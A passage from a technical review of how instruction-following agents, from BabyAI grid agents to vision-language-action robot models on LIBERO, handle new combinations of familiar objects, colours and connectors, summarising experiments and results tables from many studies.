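BabyAI's original network, which also used FiLM, scored 99.8% on the standard version of this level. A network of this kind can therefore score almost perfectly on the standard version and still fail almost completely on new pairs. The held-out objects could still appear in training as distractors, so the FiLM network may have learned to treat them as wrong answers, as Sikarwar and colleagues suspected their network did with green squares.

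With its separate planning module, Spilsbury and Ilin's agent needed 50 demonstrations per goal to match the best performance of the standard networks, which needed about 2,500. The agent can identify unfamiliar objects, but it received colour and type as separate numbers, and its method doesn't work for compound goals, such as those joined by "and" or "then".

*BabyAI++* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested a different kind of pairing, between the colours of floor tiles and their effects. It added tiles that could, for example, end the episode or make the agent move backwards, and gave the agent a text describing which colour had which effect. Some pairs of colour and effect occurred only in the test. On the simplest level, the success rate of the paper's best network fell from 97.5% in training conditions to 94.2% in the test, while the FiLM network's fell from 98.6% to 85.5%.

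These results are hard to interpret, because the test mixed new pairs with old ones and an agent could often succeed without reading the text. A network with no text scored 93.7% in the same test. On a harder version, the FiLM network scored 85.5% with accurate descriptions and 82.5% to 84.2% with various kinds of nonsense text. Cao and colleagues concluded that their networks had not truly learned to connect the descriptions with the world.

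### Learning the order of sub-goals

van der Meer, Pirotta and Bruni (2020), in *Exploiting Language Instructions for Interpretable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, studied the connectors directly. They trained agents by reinforcement learning on instructions such as "go to the green ball before go to the green box". Visiting the objects in the wrong order ended the episode without a reward. Some levels mixed "before" with "after", so the agent couldn't simply visit the objects in the order of their names.

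The agents learned this almost perfectly, succeeding in about 100% of missions with two objects and 98% with three. The success rate was 71% on a harder level, which could require visiting an object two or three times.

Van der Meer and colleagues also trained some agents so that a simple classifier could read the current target from their memory at every step. This encouraged the agents to keep track of their place in the instruction, and success rose to 81% on the level with repeated visits.

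They then changed the colour or type of one object to one the agent had never seen. Success ranged from 7% to 77%, and the agents that reported their targets usually did better. This tested new words and objects, not how well the agents recombine familiar ones. On the harder levels, agents trained to report their targets often avoided the familiar object, apparently because its turn had not come, but never reached the unfamiliar one.

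In *Is Feedback All You Need?*, McCallum, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2023) tested agents on new combinations of familiar parts. In training, the agents never had a yellow box as the goal and never had to put anything next to a blue ball. Other tests used a new starting corner, a new location word and new room sizes.

The training data came from an agent that acted at random, so it contained few successes on the harder levels. The researchers added two kinds of written feedback: praise when the agent completed a step of its task, and an explanation when an action had no effect, for example because a wall was in the way.

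Their score gave partial credit. "Put a yellow ball next to the green box" counts as four steps, which are going to the ball, picking it up, going to the box and putting the ball down. An agent that only reaches the ball gets 25%. Replacing the instruction with feedback during training raised the average score by about five points on both familiar and new tasks.

That gain is odd because the agent trained on feedback alone received neither the instruction nor any real feedback during this test. It could not tell which object to reach, yet it did better than an agent given the instruction. The improvement must come from something other than understanding goals, perhaps from moving around and handling objects more effectively. It also suggests that the agents with instructions made little use of them.

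### BabyAI-XGen

McCallum, Parekh and Suglia built BabyAI-XGen to avoid the problems with the standard levels. It generates the instruction first, then arranges the room so that the mission requires the intended skill. Researchers can choose which colours, objects, locations and connectors appear in training.

The agent's policy is a transformer with about 90 million parameters, trained from scratch by imitation. It receives an image of the part of the room in front of the agent. A separate language model, which stays fixed during training, turns the whole instruction into one list of numbers, so the policy can't attend to individual words. Attending to individual words was essential for recognizing new pairs in gSCAN.

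For each task, the researchers used a planning program to generate about 12,000 demonstrations. They also made a second set of the same size, in which about two thirds of the demonstrations contained mistakes. To produce these, they replaced some of the planner's actions with random ones and let the planner correct any damage. All demonstrations in both sets succeeded.

Some agents received feedback along with the flawed demonstrations. Written feedback was positive each time the agent completed a sub-goal and negative when it handled the wrong object. Numerical feedback gave the reward the agent had yet to earn, with each sub-goal worth an equal share. The researchers also trained some of these agents to predict their next feedback.

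For the test of colour and shape, yellow balls never appeared in training, either as goals or in the background, though the agents saw other yellow objects and balls of other colours. In the test missions, the agents had to pick up a yellow ball or put two objects next to each other, one of them a yellow ball.

In the connector test, each training instruction joined two "pick up" clauses with a single connector. The test instructions had more clauses and mixed connectors, as in "pick up the red ball and pick up the blue key, then pick up the green box", so the test changes both the combination of connectors and the length.

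| Training | New colour–shape pair (%) | New mixture of connectors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations, no feedback | 16.9 | 10.0 |
| Flawed and optimal demonstrations, no feedback | 15.1 | 44.4 |
| With numerical feedback | 69.6 | 69.8 |
| With numerical feedback, and predicting it | 69.4 | 71.9 |
| With written feedback | 68.0 | 59.1 |
| With written feedback, and predicting it | 69.7 | 66.1 |
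| With both kinds of feedback | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| With both kinds, and predicting written feedback | 71.7 | 69.5 |

Flawed demonstrations alone made no difference to the colour–shape test but more than quadrupled success with connectors. McCallum, Parekh and Suglia suggest that seeing sub-goals joined by "and" completed in different orders helped the agent distinguish "and" from "then" and "after". The flawed demonstrations also showed how to recover from mistakes, which helps more in longer tasks.

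Success rates may differ less per sub-goal than they do per mission in the table. If the test missions had three independent sub-goals, mission success rates of 10%, 44% and 70% would correspond to about 46%, 76% and 89% per sub-goal.

The researchers also trained agents by reinforcement learning on up to 36,000 episodes. These agents succeeded slightly less often than an agent acting at random. This is almost no evidence of whether reinforcement learning generalizes, because the agents hadn't learned the training tasks. In the original BabyAI, agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 million episodes to learn comparable tasks, even with a simpler view of the world.

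### Some sub-goals but not all

The agents without feedback also did poorly on combinations they had seen in training, where they completed some of the sub-goals in many missions but rarely all of them. The 16.9% therefore may not reflect a specific failure to combine "yellow" with "ball".

McCallum, Parekh and Suglia don't give a clear success rate for trained pairs. They report 15.1%, 69.6%, 68.0% and 70.3% for the new pair, but in another comparison they label the same four figures as results on familiar tasks. That label is probably a mistake, because they also report these figures for the new pair in a separate comparison of different amounts of data. Without a trained-pair score to compare with the 16.9%, we can't tell how much of the failure comes from the new combination.

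In another test, the agents had never seen a yellow object, but those with feedback still succeeded 66% to 69% of the time, nearly as often as with the new pair. Success with the new pair therefore doesn't require having learned yellow from yellow boxes and keys. The agents may have identified the target by its unfamiliar appearance.

Feedback, on the other hand, clearly helped when the agent received a reward for each sub-goal. Success was 12.7% with no feedback, 13.7% with a reward for finishing the whole mission, and 69.5% with a reward for each sub-goal. The whole-mission reward gave the agent no new information, because every demonstration ended in success and the reward stayed constant until the last step. A reward for each sub-goal changes during the mission, so the agent can tell how far it has got.

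The agents trained with feedback also received it during the test. Those that relied on written feedback did very badly without it, but agents that received both kinds and were trained to predict the written kind kept 70% to 80% of their success. The scores of around 70% therefore come from an agent that gets help during the task, which is an easier test than working alone from an instruction.

The feedback could have let the agent guess, by picking up one object after another until it was told it had the right one. To check, McCallum, Parekh and Suglia ended each mission as soon as the agent picked up a wrong object. Agents with feedback did about as well as before, while the success of those without it fell to 65–70% of its original level. So the agents without feedback had been guessing more. But this check used familiar tasks, so it doesn't rule out guessing with the new pair.

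These results suggest that feedback mainly helps the agent track its progress and finish what it has started. The feedback comes from hand-written rules that have full access to the simulated world and can detect a completed sub-goal in any combination. Outside a simulation, a learned reward might have to replace these rules.

More demonstrations did not solve the problem. Quadrupling the number of optimal demonstrations raised success by only about four percentage points without feedback, to 17%, and from 54% to 70% with numerical feedback. Enlarging the policy from 10 million to 90 million parameters raised success from 65% to 70% with numerical feedback and made almost no difference without feedback.

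The researchers conclude that the models fail because they have difficulty combining familiar parts, not because they are too small. But even the largest of these models is small, and all of them compress the instruction in the same way and learn from the same few tasks. They acknowledge that larger, pretrained models may behave differently.

### Language models on BabyAI

Language models can attempt BabyAI if the program describes the agent's view in words, such as "a key 1 step to the right". BabyAI is part of BALROG, a collection of games for testing language models. BALROG's results page, *Baby AI*, gives OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o a score of 77.6%, which fell to 62% when images were added. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG*, the BabyAI test has five tasks, and a model gets no credit for completing part of a mission.

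By 2025, scores on another version were close to the maximum. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) reports 87.8% for Qwen3-235B, 93.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 96.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained further with reinforcement learning. The small model was competitive with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

That version may be much easier. *PriorZero* (2026) appears to use the same version, in which the agent gets a list of objects with their positions and can choose an action such as "go to red ball 1". The program then moves the agent there. On a level that mixes all four verbs with location words, a system trained this way reached an average score of 0.96 out of 1.

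Results can be far worse when a model has to choose every turn and step. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), Jev completed 20.8% of 250 missions, including half of the "go to" missions but only 2% of those that required putting one object next to another. It often kept trying to walk forward into obstacles. Adding BALROG's instructions, which explain that this has no effect, raised its score only to 25.6%. Two openly available models got stuck in the same way and scored 16.8% and 4.8%.

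Jev's low score thus comes largely from trouble with movement, and the high scores elsewhere may be due in large part to not having to handle movement. All of these scores are weak evidence about unseen combinations, because none of the tests holds any combinations out.

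## Agents trained by reward in simulated 3D rooms

Unlike the reinforcement-learning agents in BabyAI-XGen, agents in simulated 3D rooms have learned their training tasks. They learn from camera images and a reward that the simulator computes. Their instructions are short and usually pair a verb with an object or a colour with a shape.

### Lifting objects that the agent had only looked for

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, put an agent in a small room built with the Unity game engine. The agent sees the room in first person and has 26 actions, which move its body, turn its head, or grip, raise and rotate an object. Even "find a toothbrush" takes about 20 steps.

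The agent uses a standard network design that does not separate verbs from nouns. Convolutional layers process the image, a recurrent network processes the instruction, and another recurrent network combines the two over time and chooses actions.

In the lifting experiment, the agent learned to find 43 objects but to lift only 31 of them. The other 12, mostly vehicles, occurred only in "find" instructions. To find an object, the agent had to come within two metres and look at it for five steps without picking it up. To lift an object, it had to hold it more than half a metre high for two seconds. When the agent was first told to lift a helicopter or a train, it succeeded almost every time. The room contained two objects, so an agent that ignored the noun would have picked the wrong one about half the time.

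Lifting works the same way for any object in this simulation, so the agent needed no new movement. In that respect, the test is more like gSCAN's red-square test than its "pull while spinning" test.

Putting an object down in the right place is harder than lifting it, because the agent has to carry it there, avoid obstacles such as the head of the bed, and let go gently. In training, the agent learned to lift every small object but to put only some of them on a bed or a tray. It then put ten other objects, which it had only learned to lift, where it was told over 90% of the time. With three small objects in the room and two places to put them, a random choice would be right one time in six.

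The agent had much more trouble with "not". Hill and colleagues trained it, again with two objects in the room, to find either a named object or something that was *not* the named object. After learning to negate six nouns, it scored 100% on those six but only 40% on eight held-out nouns, which is below chance. Told to find something other than a racket, it would usually go to the racket. Held-out accuracy rose to 60% with 40 training nouns and 78% with 100, although accuracy on the trained nouns fell to 91%. The largest set also added furniture and appliances, so it increased the variety of objects as well as their number.

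### The same task seen from above

Hill and colleagues then gave the same type of network the same task in two worlds, the 3D room and a 9 × 9 grid seen from above. The agent learned to pick up ten objects but to put only three of them on a bed. The test was to put the other seven there.

| World | Trained objects (%) | Held-out objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed view of the whole room | 99 | 40 |
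| Grid, view centred on the agent | 93 | 60 |
| 3D room, first-person view | 99 | 63 |

Most of the advantage of the 3D room came from having a view that moves with the agent. In a fixed view, a bed two squares to the agent's left appears in a different part of the picture for each square the agent stands on. When the view moves with the agent, that bed always appears in the same part of the picture, so the agent can reuse what it learned elsewhere in the room.

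The moving view also hid part of the room, which might have helped by forcing the agent to remember more. To test this, Hill and colleagues enlarged the view until it always showed the whole room. Success on held-out objects was 64%, so the benefit did not come from hiding part of the room.

gSCAN's networks also get a fixed map, which may have contributed to their failures. But a moving view is not enough by itself, since the BabyAI-XGen agents had one and still did poorly on new pairs.

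The number of training objects may matter more than the view. In the same 3D room, the agent put held-out objects in place over 90% of the time after practising with about 20 objects, and 63% of the time after practising with three. The two experiments differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the results for "not".

The choice of world made less difference for pairs of colour and shape. Agents trained on 96 of 100 pairs scored 97% on the other four in a 3D room and 91% in a grid. With only five agents in each world, that difference could easily be due to chance.

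Hill and colleagues also turned the colour–shape task into a still-image test. A network with nearly the same design was given the first frame of an episode and had to predict whether the target was on the left or the right. It scored 95% on trained pairs and 80% on new ones, while the agent that could move around scored 100% on both. Hill and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of views the agent gets of each object, which works like extra training data. However, the agent could also approach the objects for a better look during the test, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

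These agents may not have needed language to learn to treat colour and shape separately. In another grid experiment, some agents received no instruction and had to find out by trial which of two kinds of object earned a reward. In episodes where the first choice was right, their success rate fell on new colour–shape pairs by about as much as it did for agents that were told the target.

### Learning single words before pairs

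Lin, Azaman and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement*, measured how much training an agent needs before it can handle new pairs of colour and shape. The agent received an instruction such as "red sphere" and had to walk to that object, one of four in a room. It trained on 20 of the 25 possible pairs of five colours and five shapes. The red capsule, green cube, blue cylinder, yellow prism and black sphere were never its target during training.

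The agent earned 10 points for reaching the target and lost points for hitting walls or wrong objects, or for running out of time. Lin and colleagues found that its average score reached 9 on the trained pairs after 67,400 training episodes and on the held-out pairs after 94,800. An agent tested as soon as it masters its training tasks may therefore seem worse at handling new combinations than it would after more practice on those same tasks.

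Other agents first learned single words. Told only "black", they had to find the black object, whatever its shape. When they moved on to pairs of words, they reached a score of 9 on the trained pairs after 600 episodes and on the held-out pairs after 5,500. Agents that had not first learned single words needed about 100 and 20 times as many episodes, respectively.

Those ratios leave out the 168,000 episodes of single-word training. If we count them, learning the held-out pairs this way took almost twice as long as training on pairs from the start. Some of the speedup must also come from the agent having already learned to move around the room.

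Stronger evidence for starting with single words comes from a harder test, which used instructions like "red sphere cylinder" for a target of two red objects side by side. No agent had trained on such instructions. Agents that had learned single words and then pairs averaged about 5.5 points, whether or not the colours and shapes had been paired in training. Agents trained only on pairs, for the same total number of episodes, averaged −8 on familiar pairings and −23 on new ones. They did worse than similar agents whose training stopped at 67,400 episodes, so longer training on pairs did not make up for not learning the words separately.

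The way the agent reads its instruction also affects how fast it learns. Lin and colleagues compared four methods, without any single-word training:

| Method of reading the instruction | Episodes for trained pairs (thousands) | Episodes for held-out pairs (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate codes for colour and shape | 67 | 95 |
| Text network trained from scratch | 116 | 186 |
| BERT, pretrained on text | 109 | not reached by 200 |
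| CLIP, pretrained on images with captions | 56 | 73 |

CLIP's representations of the instructions clearly separated colours from shapes, while BERT's overlapped. Lin and colleagues suggest that BERT had trouble because it learned from text alone. With CLIP, the agent also averaged 6.9 points on instructions that named one of five colours it had never encountered, such as "cyan prism", although this tests new words rather than new combinations. The simple codes did well partly because they give the agent colour and shape as separate inputs, so it doesn't have to separate them itself.

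*Human-like Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Synthetic Environments* (Lin, Kumar and Tan, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found similar generalization with longer instructions. These included words such as "few" and "those", or described one object's position relative to another, as in "green capsule on red cube". The researchers held out a fifth of the instructions and trained agents on the rest until they succeeded 80% of the time. The agents then succeeded on 76% to 79% of the held-out instructions.

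Agents that had to learn all eight prepositions at once were still at chance (25%) on the training tasks after 3.5 million episodes, so their difficulty was in learning those tasks rather than in generalizing to new combinations. Agents that started with two or four prepositions went on to learn all eight.

### Adding up the value of an action

In *Learning Compositional Tasks from Language Instructions*, Logeswaran, Carvalho and Lee (2023) designed an agent to recombine what it had learned. It works in a simulated kitchen and follows instructions written by people, such as "Pick the knife and slice the bread." It learned to pick things up and to do 15 two-step tasks, in which it placed one object in another or sliced something with a knife.

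Ten more two-step tasks were held out of training. Five used new pairs of objects, such as the potato and the plate. The other five used an object that the agent had not encountered in that type of task. For example, the agent had picked up lettuce but never sliced it.

The agent first identifies which part of the instruction to follow next. Each correct interaction with an object completes a sub-goal and earns a reward, so the agent can count the sub-goals it has finished. An attention mechanism uses this count to weight the words in the instruction. It might give the most weight to "knife" at the start and to "lettuce" once the agent is holding the knife. The result is a vector, $t$, that represents the current sub-goal. The agent then compares $t$ with nearby objects to get a second vector, $v$, that represents the object it needs.

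Next, the agent estimates the value of each possible action, meaning the total future reward it can expect, and takes the action with the highest value. For an interaction $b$ (such as "slice") with an object $o$, the estimate is

$$Q(b,o) = f_{\text{act}}(b \mid e,t,v) + f_{\text{obj}}(o \mid t)$$

where $e$ represents what the agent sees. The agent can learn a high score for "slice" by slicing bread and a high score for "lettuce" by picking lettuce up. Adding the two gives a sensible value for slicing lettuce, which it has never been asked to do. By contrast, if the network had a separate output for every pair of interaction and object, training would never have taught it that slicing lettuce can be the right action.

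| Agent | Trained tasks, new wording (%) | New pairs of objects (%) | Object new to the task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network reads the whole instruction | 65 | 26 | 13 |
| Gated attention, an earlier design | 85 | 66 | 34 |
| Sub-goals, separate value for each pair | 85 | 44 | 34 |
| Sub-goals, added values | 87 | 94 | 91 |

Adding the values made almost no difference on trained tasks but more than doubled success on new ones. (The new tasks scored even higher than the trained ones, perhaps because there were only ten of them.)

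The plain recurrent agent did far worse than Hill and colleagues' agent, although both had ordinary networks. This is probably partly because the plain recurrent agent had only 15 two-step tasks to learn from, while Hill and colleagues' agent had dozens of objects in its Unity room. If so, a special network design matters most when the training data contain few combinations.

The kitchen agent also had help that a real robot would lack. A program identified every object in view, the layout never changed, and the agent relied on the simulator to count its finished sub-goals. As with the feedback in BabyAI-XGen, this meant the agent didn't have to track its own progress.

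Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning*, also designed an agent to recombine reusable policies, using a language model to parse the instruction. It did better on 162 tasks than an agent without this structure, which reached 80% with the same amount of experience.

### Longer instructions and larger worlds

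Most of these tests recombine two parts, but Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023) used more complex instructions, set in simulated homes, in *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks*. They kept a pretrained language model fixed and trained small networks to feed it images and turn its output into actions. The agent chose from 70 ready-made skills, such as picking up an apple, so it didn't have to learn the movements.

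After training on 150,000 instructions, the agent succeeded nearly 100% of the time on those instructions, even in new homes. On 1,000 unseen tasks, it succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 25% for the best alternative. Those tasks included indirect descriptions and "if" statements as well as new combinations. In one test, agents that had never had to move more than two objects had to move three, and all of them did poorly. Moving a third object also makes the task longer. Further training on three-object instructions brought success close to 100%.

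Training by reward may itself help generalization. Szot and colleagues found that, for any given number of episodes, the same network did worse when it imitated demonstrations from a fully trained agent than when it learned by reinforcement. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, trained a vision-language-action model both ways on a simulated pick-and-place task. Reinforcement learning had a large advantage when starting positions changed or objects moved during the task, a moderate advantage for unfamiliar objects and wording, and none for unfamiliar backgrounds and textures. These tests mostly introduced new elements instead of recombining familiar ones, but they suggest that reward helps mainly with carrying out a task.

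Reward-trained agents have done much worse in a two-dimensional game where they gather materials and build things. *CrafText Benchmark* (Volovikova, Gorbov and colleagues, 2025) tested four agents in this game, and the best three succeeded on 40% to 45% of their training goals. They succeeded on 22% to 28% of new combinations, such as building a square from stone after using stone and building squares separately. Unfamiliar wording may explain some of that drop, since they succeeded on only 35% to 36% of the training goals when the instructions were reworded.

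*Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in the same game of instructions that join whole goals, such as "craft a furnace and then collect wood". One agent, given a human-written plan one step at a time, succeeded on 43% of the combinations it had trained on but only about 22% of new ones. Since a person had already interpreted the instructions, most of the difficulty must have been in carrying out the plan.

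This agent succeeded at single goals 56% to 65% of the time. If failures were independent, it would complete two goals 31% to 42% of the time. That range is close to its score on trained combinations and well above its score on new ones. The comparison is rough because the goals vary in difficulty and some instructions may join more than two.

The simulator checked success directly in all of these experiments, so none depended on a learned reward. But an agent can earn a correct reward without having learned to follow the instruction. To make a furnace in the game, an agent must first make a wooden pickaxe and collect stone, steps that other instructions also require. An agent can therefore earn many rewards by learning one general routine and ignoring much of the instruction. The 2025 agents also received a small bonus for each new achievement, whether or not the instruction included it.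 The 2026 experiments counted an instruction as completed only if the agent achieved everything in it and nothing extra.

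## Robots told to take a familiar object to a different familiar place

A robot arm has to produce every movement itself, and it usually learns from demonstrations instead of rewards. Most recent tests of whether robots can recombine familiar goals use vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers build a VLA by training a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text to recognize and locate objects, on recordings from many robots. They then train it further, or fine-tune it, on demonstrations of the tasks it will have to do.

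A demonstration records the camera images, the instruction and the arm's movements. π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, learns to predict the next short run of movements, called a chunk. It starts from random noise and turns the noise into a chunk over several steps. During fine-tuning, its network $v$ learns which way to go from the noise to the demonstrated chunk by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v(x_t,t,o,\ell)-(a-\varepsilon)\big\|^2,\qquad x_t=(1-t)\,\varepsilon+t\,a$$

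where $a$ is the demonstrated chunk, $\varepsilon$ is the noise, $t$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $o$ is what the robot observes and $\ell$ is the instruction. If the images are enough to predict the movement, this loss gives the network no reason to read the instruction.

*LIBERO* (2023) introduced a set of simulated manipulation tasks for studying how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next, and it has become a standard test for VLAs. It has four main suites, each with ten tasks and 50 demonstrations per task:

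- In the Object suite, the robot puts a named object in a basket.
- The Goal suite has one scene and ten different goals, such as putting the wine bottle on the rack or turning on the stove.
- In the Spatial suite, the robot has to find the right bowl from a description of where it is, then put it on a plate.
- The Long suite has longer tasks.

### Twenty new tasks from old parts

Li built the test set libero-ood from the first three suites. Each of its twenty tasks combines two halves that the robot has learned separately. Six tasks use the unchanged Goal scene with new pairs, such as the wine bottle and the stove. Another six take a bowl from a Spatial scene to the stove or the cabinet instead of the plate. The remaining eight add objects from the Object suite, such as orange juice that has to go on the stove.

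Li ran each task ten times with four VLAs that succeed about 95% of the time on the original suites. The last column of the table shows what happened when Li changed the instruction partway through.

| Model | Tasks based on Goal (%) | Tasks based on Spatial (%) | All twenty (%) | All twenty, instruction switched midway (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 32 | 11 | 21 | 2 |
| π0-FAST | 13 | 17 | 15 | 35 |
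| π0 | 2 | 16 | 9 | 69 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Li started the robot with the instruction for one trained task and switched to the instruction for another about halfway through. To have the robot put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet, for example, Li would first give it "put the cream cheese in the bowl" and later "put the bowl on top of the cabinet". This raised π0's success rate from 9% to 69% without further training.

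### Blending two trained tasks inside the model

A more elaborate method raised π0's success to 83%. It works on the model's hidden states, the numbers that each layer computes for each word of the instruction as the model processes it:

1. Li ran π0 on 20 demonstrations of a trained task and recorded the hidden states at every moment.
2. Averaging these over all moments and demonstrations gave one set of numbers for the task, which Li calls its text latent.
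3. For each new task, Li chose two trained tasks, one with the right grasp and one with the right destination.
4. While π0 attempted the new task, Li added a changing mixture of the two text latents to its hidden states.

To check that a text latent captures a task, Li replaced the instruction with blank spaces. π0 then succeeded 16% to 28% of the time on the original suites. Adding the right text latent brought the success rate back to between 81% and 94%.

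In the blending step, π0 still receives the new instruction. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the two text latents, Li's formula for the hidden states $h$ at step $i$ simplifies to

$$h(i) \leftarrow h(i) + (1-2\alpha)(T_1-T_2), \qquad \alpha = i/\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is about the length of an ordinary episode and $\alpha$ stops rising at 1. At the start, the formula adds the first task and subtracts the second, which pushes π0 towards the cream cheese. The push weakens to zero by the midpoint and then reverses, so that by the end π0 is heading for the cabinet.

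Li concludes that π0 had learned the separate skills but couldn't combine them by itself. The evidence is good, because the text latents come from π0's own processing of trained tasks and contain no demonstration of the new path. If π0 had been unable to grasp the cream cheese or release something on the cabinet, blending the latents could hardly have made it do both.

However, π0 reached 83% with Li's help, not with an instruction alone. Li chose which two tasks to blend and when to move from one to the other, and shortened the transition for one task whose object and destination were close together. The new instruction also mattered, since success with blending fell to 25% when Li blanked it out.

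The conclusion is also much weaker for the other models. Switching instructions lowered UniVLA from 21% to 2% and left OpenVLA-OFT at zero. Li acknowledges that some VLAs may never have formed separate skills that could be recombined.

### Names that stand for places

After the instruction is switched, in the second half of the episode, π0 is holding cream cheese while instructed to put the bowl on the cabinet. It goes to the cabinet anyway, so its movement can't depend much on whether it is holding a bowl.

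Li tested this by moving objects. In the orange juice task, the juice stands where the wine bottle stood in training, and the wine bottle stands where the cream cheese was. Li gave π0 the text latent and the word representations for putting the wine bottle on the cabinet. π0 picked up the orange juice, though the wine bottle was still within reach. This method succeeded 85% of the time over the four Goal-based tasks with swapped objects. Similarly, π0 would put an object in a basket when steered towards "on the stove" if the basket stood where the stove had been.

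Li ran a simpler test of all four models on the Object suite, where the target is at the centre of the scene in five tasks and in the top-right corner in the other five. Li replaced the ten instructions with two, asking for "cream cheese" whenever the target was at the centre and "alphabet soup" whenever it was in the corner. The models still succeeded 86% to 99% of the time, although the real cream cheese and soup were often elsewhere. When Li kept the correct names but moved the targets to other positions, every model scored zero. The arm went to the old position and put whatever it found there in the basket.

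These models took "cream cheese" to mean something like "the thing at this position". π0's 83% therefore shows that it can combine a familiar grasping place with a familiar release place, but not that it recognizes the objects. Relying on position also doesn't explain why π0 failed initially. Every object in the unchanged Goal scene is where it was in training, so π0 could have succeeded by going to the remembered places in the right order.

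Newer models do better on these tasks. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Video-Action Generalization Gap via Temporal Ratio*, Mishra, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that π0.5, Physical Intelligence's successor to π0, succeeded on 41.7% of the Goal-based tasks and 36.7% of the Spatial-based ones. Their own policy reached 80.3% and 58.6%. It uses a model pretrained on internet video to predict how the scene will look over the next second or two, and a smaller network computes the robot's movements from the partly finished prediction.

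The prediction helped only if the smaller network used it. In one failure, the video model correctly predicted the new task while the arm carried out an old one. Mishra and colleagues measured the ratio of the smaller network's attention on the predicted frames to its attention on the current one, and found that versions with a higher ratio generalized better. They chose their best version after trying many on these same tasks, so its scores are probably somewhat inflated.

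### The vision shortcut

A robot's behavior when it fails gives a clue about the cause. *Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly released models on five new object-place pairs in LIBERO's Goal scene, with 150 trials per pair, and recorded whether each robot did the instructed task or one of the ten trained tasks.

| Model | Six trained pairs (%) | New pairs (%) | Did a trained task with the same object (%) | Did a trained task with the same destination (%) | Completed no task (%) |
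|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.4 | 50.9 | 38.4 | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| π0-FAST | 88.8 | 19.5 | 41.9 | 4.1 | 33.7 |
| π0 | 94.6 | 2.9 | 9.6 | 48.8 | 38.1 |
| GR00T N1.7 (Nvidia) | 96.1 | 2.0 | 39.3 | 25.5 | 31.3 |

When π0.5 failed, it usually picked up the right object and took it to a destination from its training. For example, when told to put the wine bottle on the stove, it put the bottle on the rack. π0 more often completed a trained task with the right destination but the wrong object. Almost no failures ended in a trained task that had nothing in common with the instruction.

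Yang and colleagues think the failures are partly due to a vision shortcut, in which the policy infers its task from the scene and neglects the instruction. This explanation fits the wine bottle well, because in training a robot holding the bottle always took it to the rack or the top of the cabinet, so seeing the bottle in the gripper already narrows down the destination. It fits π0's failures less well, because π0 must have neglected the object's name before it was holding anything.

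Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested for the shortcut by removing the instruction from LIBERO's original tasks. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 69.1% of the time, π0.5 51.7% and π0 18.5%. None of them succeeded more than about 10% of the time in the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share one scene, whereas in the other suites the scene often reveals the task.

They also made new instructions for LIBERO's scenes, some involving objects the robots had never handled. Given a new instruction, π0.5 carried it out in 13.2% of trials and did the scene's original task instead in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. On one group of these instructions, removing the original task's target object from the scene raised average success from 20% to 40%, which suggests that the familiar object had been drawing the robots away from the right one.

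Fang and colleagues tried to correct this by exaggerating the effect of the instruction. Their method predicts a movement with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and another without it, $a_{\text{uncond}}$, and then uses

$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

with $\omega$ above 1. This raised π0.5's success on the new instructions to 16.8%, or 21.7% with a separately trained network supplying the prediction without language. That is still low, and one reason may be that the instruction itself can mislead the robot.

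Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, separated the two influences by asking for a different object in an unchanged scene. OpenVLA-OFT and two other models went to the position used in the scene's original task, so the instruction barely affected them. π0 and π0-FAST, and usually π0.5, went to where the requested object had been in its own training scene. These three models responded to the instruction, but the object's name directed them only to a location from training, much as Li had found.

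π0.5 turned out to know more than its movements showed. When the researchers moved a named object, the network's attention for the name followed it to the new position, but the arm reached the object in only 29 of 200 trials. They then blocked one or the other of two routes by which the instruction affects movement. Blocking the route through the image reduced the 29 to zero. Blocking the direct route from the instruction to the movements raised it to 64. With every object in its usual place, π0.5 didn't need the direct route at all and reached the target in 199 of 200 trials without it.

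They strengthened the route through the image while suppressing the direct route. On LIBERO's Object tasks with moved targets, this raised success from 16.6% to 40.8% without further training. It did not help with the barbecue sauce, which π0.5 apparently could not connect with its name. Exaggerating the whole instruction, as Fang and colleagues did, strengthens both routes and so can reinforce the mistake.

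### Training on changed instructions

Yang and colleagues tried to prevent the vision shortcut during fine-tuning. They placed four coloured cubes and four plates of the same colours in a LIBERO scene, which gives 16 instructions of the form "pick the yellow cube and place it on the green plate". They fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations of each of the four pairs with matching colours and tested on the other 12 pairs.

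This test is hard because the cube and plate colours always match in the demonstrations, so a policy can do every demonstrated task while ignoring one of the two colour words. Each cube also starts in the same quarter of the table as the plate of its colour, so no demonstration shows the arm carrying a cube from one quarter to another.

The CRAFT method (Counterfactual Skill-Representation Alignment for Fine-Tuning) keeps an image from a demonstration and changes the instruction to one that nobody demonstrated. This is difficult because no recording shows the right movement for the new combination of image and instruction.

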